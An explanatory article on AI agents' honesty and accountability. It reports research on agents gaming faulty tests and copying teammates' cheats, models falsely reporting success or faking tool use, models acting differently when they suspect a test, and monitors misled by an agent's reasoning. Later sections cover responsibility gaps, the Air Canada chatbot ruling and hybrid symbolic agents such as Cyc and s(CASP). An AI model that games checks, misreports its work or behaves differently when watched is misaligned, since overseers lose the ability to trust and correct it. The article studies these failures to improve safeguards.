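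The problem affects more than one model. In 100 simulated hacking challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Six other models did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real network. The newest Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that somebody was testing their conduct, so they may have improved partly by getting better at recognizing tests.

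Järviniemi and colleagues studied hacking exercises and offer no evidence about other kinds of work, such as booking flights. Still, the models' answers did not always match their actions. Mythos 5, for example, could often give the right answer about the maintainer and then do the opposite. Interviewing an agent may therefore give a misleading picture of its character.

### Misconduct among several agents

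Many products now divide a job among several agents, which creates more ways to fail the user. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, but 94% did when they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

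Even a reviewer that catches cheats may not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too. Vaid thinks an accepted cheat acts as permission, but since a rejected cheat can't give much permission, cheating probably also spreads because agents see a method that works.

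Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, at least before the system had accepted a cheat. When nobody objected, a single cheater led 61 of 80 teammates to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The experiments covered only programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Cheating isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also carried over less when agents passed on only their notes. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%.

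A team of agents can also fail its user when no member does anything dishonest. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000, but no program could do both, so the agents had to choose between them. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap between teams and single agents was only three points for the same model, the smallest of the five models tested. How an agent behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies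 will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviors accounted for 84% of the difference on the sepsis task, but explained the news results much less clearly. Users often want agents to stay within their assigned parts, and overstepping can harm other people, as when an agent removed a stranger from a gym waitlist. But in the sepsis task, no agent's part included protecting the patients.

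The best way to make a team of agents safer was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any agent's work, and to have the coordinating agent write down the safety requirements before dividing up the job. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. All the models came from Anthropic, so it's unclear how well the best approach works for other companies' models. A travel product that uses separate agents for flights, hotels and payments could easily apply it by making one of them responsible for whether the whole trip works.

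### Training good character

Developers can try to train honesty and loyalty directly by rewarding good conduct in situations where models misbehave, but users will put agents in situations nobody trained for. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) found that training in the reasons for good conduct can carry over to such situations. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

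This makes sense, because a reason such as "the maintainer never agreed to take part" applies to cases that no list of examples covers. But Anthropic's interpretability team was much less optimistic in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

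The two findings are compatible, since training in reasons may be an exception to a generally discouraging pattern. The July test fits the team's view better. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over well to direct questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues similarly found that standard safety training removed misbehavior in chat-like tests but not in tests of agents. A fictional dilemma is probably closer to a chat than to a long job that keeps failing, so the results in *Teaching Claude Why* don't yet show that an agent will stay honest during such a job.

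### Training and checking honest reports

Training an agent to report failure honestly seems easier than training good character in general, because developers can check its reports against what it did. OpenAI gave o3 impossible tasks, rewarded it for admitting failure, and reported fewer false claims. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, yet Smyth and colleagues found that when those models left files unread, 94% of their reports were misleading. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible apparently doesn't teach it to admit that it stopped early on a possible one.

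Smyth and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's final report with a full record of its actions that the agent can't alter. They describe an incident, investigated by METR, where OpenAI agents expected a grader to read their records. At least 96 of about 1,300 records showed clear signs of faked tool use. A developer can reduce this risk by storing the record where the agent can't write to it.

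A second AI model can do the comparison, but Advani found that AI judges take a confident closing message as evidence that the work is done. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can also be misled. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's bad arguments made its actions look acceptable. A judge should therefore check the actual outcome before it reads the agent's account. In the rebooking case, that means retrieving the reservation from the airline and checking the name, date and price.

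## Accountability

Accountability means that someone has to explain an action to the people it affected and bear the consequences. Suppose the passenger finds that the agent spent $480 on the trip, although it was supposed to ask before spending more than $400. The passenger will want to know what happened and who will pay.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a boss, a court or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. The forum also needs a standard to judge by, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* gives a definition by Olsen that includes one. In the rebooking case, the actor is the company that sells the agent, the forum is the passenger and perhaps later a court,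 and the standard is the $400 instruction.

For Bovens, accountability requires only that consequences be possible. An ombudsman who can't fine anyone still counts as a forum, because a parliament may act on the findings. But if a company can ignore complaints without risk to itself, offering a complaints form and replying politely doesn't make it accountable.

People often confuse accountability with responsibility, liability and transparency. Responsibility can mean a duty to do something or a causal link to an outcome. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats an example of the causal kind, in which someone leaves a bus seat empty and two people meet because of it and marry. That person may be responsible for the marriage, but nobody will demand an explanation. Liability is a legal duty to pay or accept a penalty. A company can meet its liability by refunding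 the $80 automatically, without ever finding out what went wrong or giving an account of it. Transparency makes information available, but Bovens points out that no particular forum has to examine it.

### Whether an agent can answer for itself

Most work on accountable AI concerns the people who build and deploy it. Cranefield and Oren ask what a software agent would need in order to take part in accountability itself, both by giving accounts and by demanding them from others. In the process they describe, an actor gives information to a forum (the party it answers to), the two debate it, and the forum reaches a judgment.

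In a fictional example of accountability after an earthquake, a delivery robot arrives hours late, and the human operator asks why. The robot explains that it gave way to a rescue robot and then met an obstacle that wasn't on its map. The operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. It replies that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour and tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so they can fly more often. Several drones later break down, and a supervisor calls the operator to account for not consulting a technician.

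The delivery robot can look up the explicit rules it followed, so its account is more trustworthy than a language model's would be.

The judgment phase is harder. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. This works only if the sanction matters to the agent, and a fine has no effect on a program that owns nothing. In their example, the robot received a correction, which arguably works better on software than on people. But a correction doesn't compensate anyone hurt by the delay.

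*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reviews the dispute among philosophers over whether machines can be moral agents. Some think a system with sufficiently complex reasoning could qualify. Others require consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. The paper agrees with those who conclude that accountability can't pass to machines.

In practice, the two views are fairly easy to combine. An agent can supply information and answer questions, while a person or organization bears the consequences. This arrangement fails if nobody can find that person or organization. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the case of a harmful AI with no identifiable owner as a gap we should try to fix. Requiring whoever launches an agent to pay a deposit would help, but the money would still come from a person.

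### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that it may be unfair to hold even the makers and users of a learning machine responsible for what it does. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
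3. The programmer of a learning machine doesn't write its exact behavior and can't check it for errors.
4. The machine goes on learning in use, so its surroundings shape what it does, and mistakes are part of how it learns.
5. Often nobody can supervise it, because it has more information than its operator or acts too quickly.
6. Society won't give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs.

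Matthias argues that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. One of his examples is an elevator that learns from traffic in its building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor during an important meeting. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, noting that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control and that the agent isn't a legal person.

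The fourth premise fits today's agents less well than it fits the elevator. A language model's weights usually stay fixed between updates, so its developer can test the same model that customers will use. But the agent's behavior also depends on its memory and on whatever it reads, so testing can't cover everything.

The first premise seems too strong to me if it requires control over each particular mistake. A developer may not know that an agent will overspend on a particular trip but still know that agents sometimes exceed spending limits. Matthias anticipates this reply and rejects it, arguing that a statistic about elevators is no guarantee against errors. But a known error rate is a good reason to add a hard limit, warn customers or delay the product, and the developer controls those decisions. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible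 for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, takes the opposite view, that too many people are responsible. Kiener holds that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. Suppose a careful truck driver kills a child through bad luck. The parents are still entitled to ask the driver what happened, and it would be callous for the driver to shrug it off. Being answerable doesn't mean deserving punishment, and the driver can avoid blame by showing that they took care. If the truck drives itself, the engineers, testers, interface designers and users may all be answerable.

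Kiener's account explains well why "the software did it" is such an unsatisfying reply. Kiener acknowledges that having so many responsible people is difficult to deal with in practice. A passenger with five companies to ask may be referred from one to the next.

Other philosophers are less worried. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process, so technology doesn't create the gap. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, questions why such gaps would be a problem, and *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some are welcome. It's easy to sympathize in the case of an $80 overspend, since the passenger probably cares more about getting the money back than about whether anybody deserves blame.

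### Recourse, explanation and verification

*Towards Trusting Autonomous Systems* (Winikoff, 2018) proposes three prerequisites for appropriately trusting an autonomous system, one of which is compensation. Winikoff doesn't claim that they are sufficient.

Recourse is a way for someone harmed by the system to get compensation. People need it because no system is perfect. Recourse doesn't have to involve a lawsuit or a finding of fault. New Zealand, for example, insures all residents and visitors against personal injury. If a booking agent overspent by $80 on one trip in 500, covering the loss would cost 16 cents a trip, plus administrative costs.

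Explanation means the system can tell a user why it made a particular decision. The explanation also provides evidence for an insurance claim. Without it, an insurer could keep paying for the same mistake while nobody learned how to prevent it.

Verification and validation means establishing before release that a system has certain essential properties. Winikoff thinks testing can't provide enough confidence when behavior is complex, so developers also need formal methods, which use mathematics to prove what a program will do. Verification and validation is the hardest prerequisite for current agents to meet. Winikoff set aside systems that learn and change over time, and developers have no practical way to prove that a large language model will always respect a spending limit. They can much more easily verify a payment tool that blocks charges over the limit.

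### Blame and the nearest human

After an accident involving automation, the wrong person often gets blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation instead of the person.

In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident far worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

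Elish finds a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they needed to lower it. At one stage, a stall warning restarted whenever they lowered the nose. News reports covered the pilots' confusion much more than the sensors, which Airbus had already begun replacing on that model.

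Elish argues that these operators were blamed out of proportion to their control, without claiming that they made no mistakes. Blame doesn't always fall on operators in this way. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the story became public.

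The user of an AI agent can easily end up taking the blame for failures they had little control over. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns the agent software the job of protecting users from harm and rejecting false results from its tools, but gives the user final responsibility for choosing to use the service at all. This is a lot of responsibility to give users, because they usually know the least about how the service works.

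A user might approve 199 harmless requests from a programming agent, then approve the 200th without reading it. The agent then deletes a client's files. This user had more control than the Air France pilots, since there was no emergency and the user could have refused. But spending 15 seconds on each of the 200 requests would have taken 50 minutes, and the company that designed the agent could have known that people approve nearly everything.

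Who is to blame depends on what the 200th request looked like. The user was careless if it was a plainly worded question about permanently deleting all the client's files and looked different from the others. But if it was one more technical command in the same gray box, most of the blame belongs to the company, which had designed a check that was likely to fail. Either way, the user owes the client an explanation. A fair inquiry would therefore need to establish what was on the screen, how long the user had to read it, and what the company knew about its users' habits.

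### What an inquiry needs

An action log records what the agent did. Cranefield and Oren propose that an agent keep a fuller record, which they call a trace. For each decision, it includes the relevant circumstances, the options the agent considered, its choice and reasons, and the result. If the agent is a language model, an investigator should treat its stated reasons as much weaker evidence than its actions. In *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose that the environment an agent runs in automatically generate the agent's activity journal.

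An identifier links an agent to a person or company. Like a license plate, it gives investigators someone to ask, even if it doesn't show who was driving. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argues that today's agents lack verifiable identity and reliable authentication, and don't reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owners. Without an identifier, an airline that receives a suspicious booking may not know whose agent made it.

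A record of authority shows who allowed what. For the rebooking, it might state that the passenger permits this agent to spend up to $400 on this trip before midnight. *AUDITA* (2026) builds on such certificates and proposes a method for identifying which recorded actions caused a harm.

Finally, an incident report shares the findings with people outside the dispute. If one company reports that its agent misreads spending limits, competitors can check their own agents before their customers lose money. Companies have an obvious reason to keep such findings quiet, so voluntary reporting will probably miss many of them.

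Detailed logs can put privacy at risk. A complete log of the rebooking would include parts of the passenger's email and calendar, and Cranefield and Oren warn of privacy problems when an agent works for several people at once. A company could reduce the risk by keeping records of payments and approvals for years but deleting copied emails within weeks.

### Following the $480

Suppose the company's log of the passenger's trip contains these entries:

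| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 7:02 | The passenger writes, "Ask before spending more than $400" |
| 7:03 | The company's program sets the payment tool to block any single charge above $400 |
| 7:11 | The agent pays $385 for a seat on the 9:40 |
| 7:12 | The agent pays $95 for a checked bag ($40) and a flexible fare ($55), which the airline's page had preselected |
| 7:13 | The agent reports, "Done, you're on the 9:40" |

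The passenger never approved the total. The payment tool worked as the company had designed it, but the company had designed it to apply the trip's limit to each charge separately. The model had the original instruction in its input and paid anyway. The airline had also preselected an extra that the passenger didn't ask for.

Several parties contributed, as Kiener would expect, but the passenger needs only one of them to be obliged to respond. The company is the best candidate because it sold the service and made the error at 7:03. It can take up the model's behavior with the developer later. Without the entry recording that error, the company could have blamed the passenger for giving a vague instruction.

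Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy: correcting the error, compensating for harm, penalizing whoever was responsible, and preventing a repeat. The company could try to cancel the flexible fare and, if the airline refuses, pay the passenger $55. The passenger might want the full $80, but if they needed the bag and would have approved $425, they lost only the $55 they didn't want to spend. To prevent a repeat, the company should apply the limit to the whole trip. It should avoid requiring approval for every charge, since Cranefield and Oren warn that inquiries tend to add layers of bureaucracy.

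### What the law says

An early chatbot case supports holding the company to account. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. The reply linked to another page on the site, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused it.

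In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

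The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what it calculated that Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The published figures contain two addition errors of $10 each, both in Air Canada's favor, so the damages should have been $670.88. Anyone can find the errors because the tribunal had to show its work.)

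The decision has limited reach. Small-claims rulings don't bind other courts, and Moffatt won by showing negligence, which might be harder to show against a company that had tested its system thoroughly. The chatbot also gave only information, whereas an agent can make a purchase itself. Under an electronic-transactions law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The airline can therefore probably hold the passenger to the $480 purchase, and the passenger would have to recover the money from the agent's maker.

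A California law, AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, so Matthias's concern about prediction still matters in court.

The European Union's revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, such as an unwanted $55 fare.

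The EU's AI Act will also require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but not until December 2027 at the earliest, and an AI agent that books travel probably wouldn't count as high-risk. *AUDITA* argues that such rules will deliver accountability only if the records are good enough to reconstruct what happened.

Developers currently publish little evidence that people could use to hold them to account. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Unpublished tests may exist, but a customer can't use them to judge whether the company took reasonable care. Courts can partly make up for missing evidence. When Air Canada offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure.

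## How hybrid agents are built

The delivery robot in Cranefield and Oren's earthquake example could explain its delay because it could look up the rules it had followed. A language model has no such rules, but it can understand a customer who writes that "the telly I got for my mum" is cheaper now. Hybrid designs try to combine both advantages, with either explicit knowledge (knowledge-led) or a learned model (model-led) in charge.

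### Agents that reason with an ontology

McShane and Nirenburg's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute builds knowledge-led agents called Language-Endowed Intelligent Agents (LEIAs). A LEIA's knowledge starts with an ontology, a structured description of the kinds of objects and events in the world and how they relate. A lexicon links English words and phrases to the ontology's concepts. In *HARMONIC*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2024) report an ontology of 9,000 concepts and a lexicon of about 25,000 word and phrase senses.

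This knowledge helps a LEIA cope with gaps. In an example from *Knowledge Engineering in the Long Game of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a doctor says, "I think you have achalasia." A LEIA that has never encountered the word "achalasia" can still guess that it names a disease.

A LEIA also has two kinds of memory. Its episodic memory holds past events, and its situation model holds the people, objects and events that matter to the current task.

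When someone speaks to a LEIA, it translates the sentence into a meaning representation, which uses concepts from the ontology instead of English words. In a second paper titled *HARMONIC* (2025), Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues give the example of a ship's mechanic who reports that an engine is overheating. In simplified form, the robot's representation is:

- Event: DESCRIBE-MECHANICAL-PROBLEM
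- Speaker: the mechanic
- Listener: the robot
- Problem: OVERHEAT
- What is overheating: the engine in this room

The robot's knowledge includes overheating as a sign of malfunction, so it adds diagnosing the problem to its agenda, the list of goals and plans it is working on. Each goal points to one or more scripts, which are templates for plans. In the script for this goal, the robot searches its ontology for causes of overheating. It finds a blocked pipe and a faulty thermostat, and gives each a value of 0.5 because nothing yet favors either one.

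Many scripts have preconditions, which must be true before a step can start. The LEIA compares them with its situation model, and if something is missing, it looks for another script that can supply it, such as one for asking a teammate. A LEIA that booked flights might have a script for buying a ticket that requires the traveler's name, the date and the total price. If it had no price for the checked bag, it couldn't start the purchase until it found one.

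In *Metacognition in Content-Centric Computational Cognitive C4 Modeling*, Nirenburg, McShane and Oruganti (2025) let a LEIA act on an incomplete understanding if its confidence is high enough for the task, because an agent that waited for complete information would rarely act. A booking agent might need much more confidence to pay for a ticket than to open a search page. Vague or incomplete input lowers the agent's confidence, as does leaving a factor out of a decision because it would take too long to work out.

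### The search for Danny's keys

Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, in *Explaining Explaining*, show how these parts work together. In their demonstration, a person named Danny asks two simulated robots, a ground vehicle and a drone, to find keys lost in an apartment. Danny is somewhere else and communicates by typing. The search goes as follows:

1. Both robots translate Danny's request into a meaning representation. The ground vehicle leads the team, so it does the talking.
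2. The vehicle has a helper, so it puts a collaborative activity on its agenda, along with a plan to search for a lost object.
3. The plan has three preconditions. The vehicle must know what kind of object to look for, what it looks like and where somebody last saw it. The request supplies only the first, so the vehicle asks Danny about the other two, one at a time.
4. The vehicle proposes the search to the drone. The drone has its own copy of the reasoning system, so it works through many of the same steps before it agrees.
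5. The robots search the apartment, which the designers have divided into zones. Danny's answers lead the vehicle to give priority to the entryway. After finishing each zone, a robot tells the other whether it found anything.
6. The vehicle finds some keys, stops, and compares them with Danny's description. They match, so it tells the drone and then Danny.

The vehicle words its final report differently for each listener. The robots navigate by compass directions, so "north of the couch" suits the drone, but most people would prefer "behind the couch".

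Panels beside the simulation show each stage. One shows the meaning representation of Danny's request, another shows the agenda, including which preconditions the vehicle has met, and a third shows how the robot interprets what its sensors detect. A panel labeled "thoughts" describes the reasoning in English, although the robot reasons in the language of its ontology. If the vehicle asked Danny a pointless question, a viewer could find the precondition that prompted it. A viewer can't rely on a language model's written reasoning in the same way, because it can leave out whatever actually produced the answer.

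The panels cover only the knowledge-based part of the system. Learned and other data-driven components recognize objects and control movement, so no panel explains how a robot steers around a chair. Nirenburg and colleagues consider this acceptable because people don't need a robot to explain how it keeps its balance.

Language models have a small role in the reasoning part. A LEIA decides what to communicate and writes several correct sentences, and a language model picks the one that sounds best in context. If the model chooses badly, Danny gets an awkward sentence that is still correct. The group also uses language models to filter the material LEIAs learn new words and concepts from.

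The evidence for this design is a demonstration in an apartment that the designers had prepared, and Nirenburg and colleagues report no success rate. In the related ship demonstration, the designers also labeled the objects with codes for the robot to scan. Oruganti and colleagues evaluated both demonstrations only qualitatively in 2025, explaining that few existing systems were similar enough for a controlled comparison. The demonstrations show that the parts can work together, but a robot in an ordinary apartment would encounter objects that no one had described to it.

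### Language models in the same robot

A year later, the group compared the LEIA with language models in *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2026). On the same ship, the mechanic now asks the robot to fetch a new thermostat. The robot doesn't know what the part looks like, so the LEIA's precondition check leads it to ask. The researchers then replaced the LEIA with each of six language models in turn, leaving the robot's lower-level controls unchanged.

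Each model made five attempts using only what it had learned in training. It then made five more with a tool for looking up the LEIA's procedures, rewritten in plain English. The procedures required the robot to know the part's features and location before taking any physical action.

| | Without the procedures | With the procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the robot off before checking what it needed to know | 100% | 60% |
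| Made up features of the thermostat | 100% | 57% |
| Chose the right command for the search | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 47% | 83% |

The written procedures helped a lot, but the models didn't always follow them. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the procedure for fetching objects in 80% of its attempts but followed it in none. With the procedures, the models also expressed uncertainty in 93% of attempts, up from 43%, but they invented about as many facts as before.

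The right command has the robot scan for the part as it moves and stop when it detects it. The wrong one sends the robot along a stored path and relies on the language model to stop it, but the model responds too slowly, so the robot drives past the part. All 15 attempts that began with the wrong command failed, and in about a quarter of them the model still reported success.

The LEIA's results are perfect on every measure, but they aren't a fair test of its reliability. The researchers used its behavior in this scenario as the standard for judging the models, and they don't say how many trials it had. The experiment also covered only one scenario. Perhaps most importantly, the models received the precondition as text. The natural rival to a LEIA would be a model-led hybrid in which software refuses the fetch command until somebody has described the part, and the experiment didn't include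 one.

*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a similar design from another group, in which an agent built on Soar, an older cognitive architecture, would consult a language model and check the answers against its own knowledge of the situation. The researchers had built little of this integration when they wrote the paper.

### Cyc and its hand-written common sense

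Cyc is a much larger attempt to give a computer explicit knowledge. Over four decades, a team of about 50 people at the company Cycorp wrote down tens of millions of facts and rules about everyday life. Lenat and Marcus (2023) estimate in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that this took 2,000 person-years.

Much of this knowledge is so obvious that people don't usually write it down. To find it, Cycorp's staff examined ordinary sentences for things the writer assumed readers would know. In one example, someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that the wet head belongs to the horse because barns don't have heads. A staff member would record this and then look for the most general version that is still usually true, such as "animals have heads".

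Cyc answers questions by combining such rules. Lenat and Marcus use the example of a person watching their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The argument is roughly this:

1. A daughter is one's child, and people love their children, so the person loves the daughter.
2. People who see an event know who did what, so the person knows that the daughter has taken a first step.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, so the person is happy.
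4. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

Cyc reaches this conclusion by assuming that the person is not smiling and combining rules until it derives a contradiction. It records every step and the source of each fact and rule, so a user who doubts the answer can find the exact premise to dispute.

The logic is sound, but most of the premises are only usually true. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result an argument rather than a proof. Cyc often produces arguments with a hundred steps. If each step held 99% of the time and the exceptions were independent, all hundred would hold only 37% of the time.

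Cyc partly compensates by searching for arguments on both sides and preferring the more specific ones. Lenat and Marcus imagine that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of the city of Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc would then conclude that Fred, who lives in Vitoria, probably speaks Basque. The premise about Vitoria is false, because most people there speak Spanish at home. An explicit premise can be as wrong as a learned pattern, but anyone who knows the city can spot this one and correct it.

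Cyc's knowledge can also support machine learning. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a statistical program looked for links between patients' genetic mutations and their diseases, but many of the links it found were coincidences. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link. For a mutation linked to early osteoporosis, the chain implied that patients should also have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the patients' records.

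### Why expressive logic is slow

An AI travel agent might need to represent the sentence "The passenger thinks the airline promised that every connecting flight would wait," which describes a belief about a promise about a whole class of flights. Simple formats, such as lists of facts that each link two things, can't capture this. Cyc's language can, but a program that searches for everything that follows from such statements has to consider an enormous number of combinations.

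Most knowledge-based systems avoid the problem by using a simpler language. Cycorp kept its expressive language and added more than 1,100 specialized reasoners that each handle one kind of problem quickly. For example, one reasoner computes all chains of locations in advance, so Cyc can find that Austin is in the Milky Way in a single step, rather than going from the city to the state, the country and so on.

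Cyc also had a general reasoner for problems that none of the specialized ones could solve. Lenat writes in a footnote that Cycorp turned this reasoner off after it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. Cyc can therefore miss a conclusion that follows from its own rules if no specialized reasoner finds it. This is a reasonable compromise for a system that has to answer in seconds, but users can't assume there are no objections just because Cyc didn't raise any.

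### Sixteen requirements for trustworthy AI

Lenat and Marcus list sixteen abilities that a general AI should have for people to trust it where mistakes have serious consequences. The grouping below, illustrated with travel examples, is only one way to arrange them.

| Group | Requirements | Example in the rebooking case |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing conclusions | Deduction, induction, analogy, inference to the best explanation | The airline's page has no seats listed, so the flight is probably full |
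| Representing what people mean | Words like "every" and "some", words like "believes" and "hopes", context | "Every flight has a fee" needn't mean that they all have the same fee |
| Handling exceptions and disagreement | Revising conclusions, weighing arguments for and against | A new strike makes the cheapest route a bad choice |
| Understanding minds, including its own | A model of the user, knowledge of its own knowledge and limits | It realizes that it has no price for the bag |
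| Answering to people | Explanation, explicit ethical principles | It can justify the 9:40 and won't invent a death in the family |
| Being usable | Sufficient speed, sufficient language and physical skills, broad and deep knowledge | It replies before the last seat sells |

The list is mostly about reasoning. None of its sixteen requirements is that people be able to stop the system, so an agent could meet them all and still refuse to cancel a purchase.

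Lenat and Marcus don't think Cyc is sufficient on its own, because its knowledge is often not broad enough and it handles ordinary language less well than chatbots do. They suggest that Cyc could catch a language model's false statements, while the model could translate English into Cyc's formal language. GPT-3's first attempt at translation looked impressive, but the Cyc team found a mistake when they read it closely. The original sentence asked whether someone had touched a blue object on a certain date, and GPT-3's translation treated the date as the one who touched it.

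### A smaller reasoner for the same requirements

In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) propose to meet the sixteen requirements with their open-source system, s(CASP), which relies on a few general mechanisms instead of 1,100 reasoners.

"Goal-directed" means s(CASP) starts from a question and works backward. To determine whether a customer is due a refund, it would look for a rule that grants one, such as "refund the difference if the customer bought the item within 30 days and the price has dropped". It would then try to establish each condition, using further rules if necessary. If it succeeds, the path from the question to the facts serves as the explanation for its answer.

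Rules in s(CASP) can have exceptions, so a program can include the rule that birds fly and still conclude that penguins don't. The system also distinguishes a lack of evidence that something is true from evidence that it is false. A booking agent needs this distinction because finding no baggage fee on a page is different from finding a statement that bags are free.

Tudor and colleagues add two requirements. The system should detect inconsistencies, such as a person who is both sitting and standing. It should also be able to consider several possible worlds, such as a cartoon where a fish can talk and the real world, where it can't.

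In one restaurant-recommendation chatbot, a language model turns the customer's messages into facts that the reasoner, s(CASP), can use. s(CASP) identifies what information is missing, such as the budget or whether children are coming, and the chatbot asks for it. Once it has enough information, s(CASP) picks a restaurant and the language model puts the answer into ordinary English. The language model can still misunderstand the customer, for example by recording the wrong budget, and s(CASP) would then reason correctly from a false fact.

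Tudor and colleagues judge that s(CASP) fully meets 17 of the 18 requirements, compared with seven for Cyc and four for deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind language models. These are their own ratings, not test results. They credit s(CASP) with abilities that researchers demonstrated in separate programs, so no single agent has been tested against all 18 requirements. They also rate Cyc as failing on breadth of knowledge, even though they describe its collection of knowledge as vast.

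Speed remains a problem, and Tudor and colleagues acknowledge that developers often keep logic programs small because large ones can take too long to run. In a simulated household, their tools for simplifying a program in advance often cut the reasoning time to less than a second.

### Models that propose and programs that check

The simplest model-led hybrids have a language model write a short program, which ordinary software then runs. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) cites large improvements from this method on mathematical and financial problems. A program that adds $385 and $40 will return $425 every time, but the model still chooses which prices to add and may leave one out.

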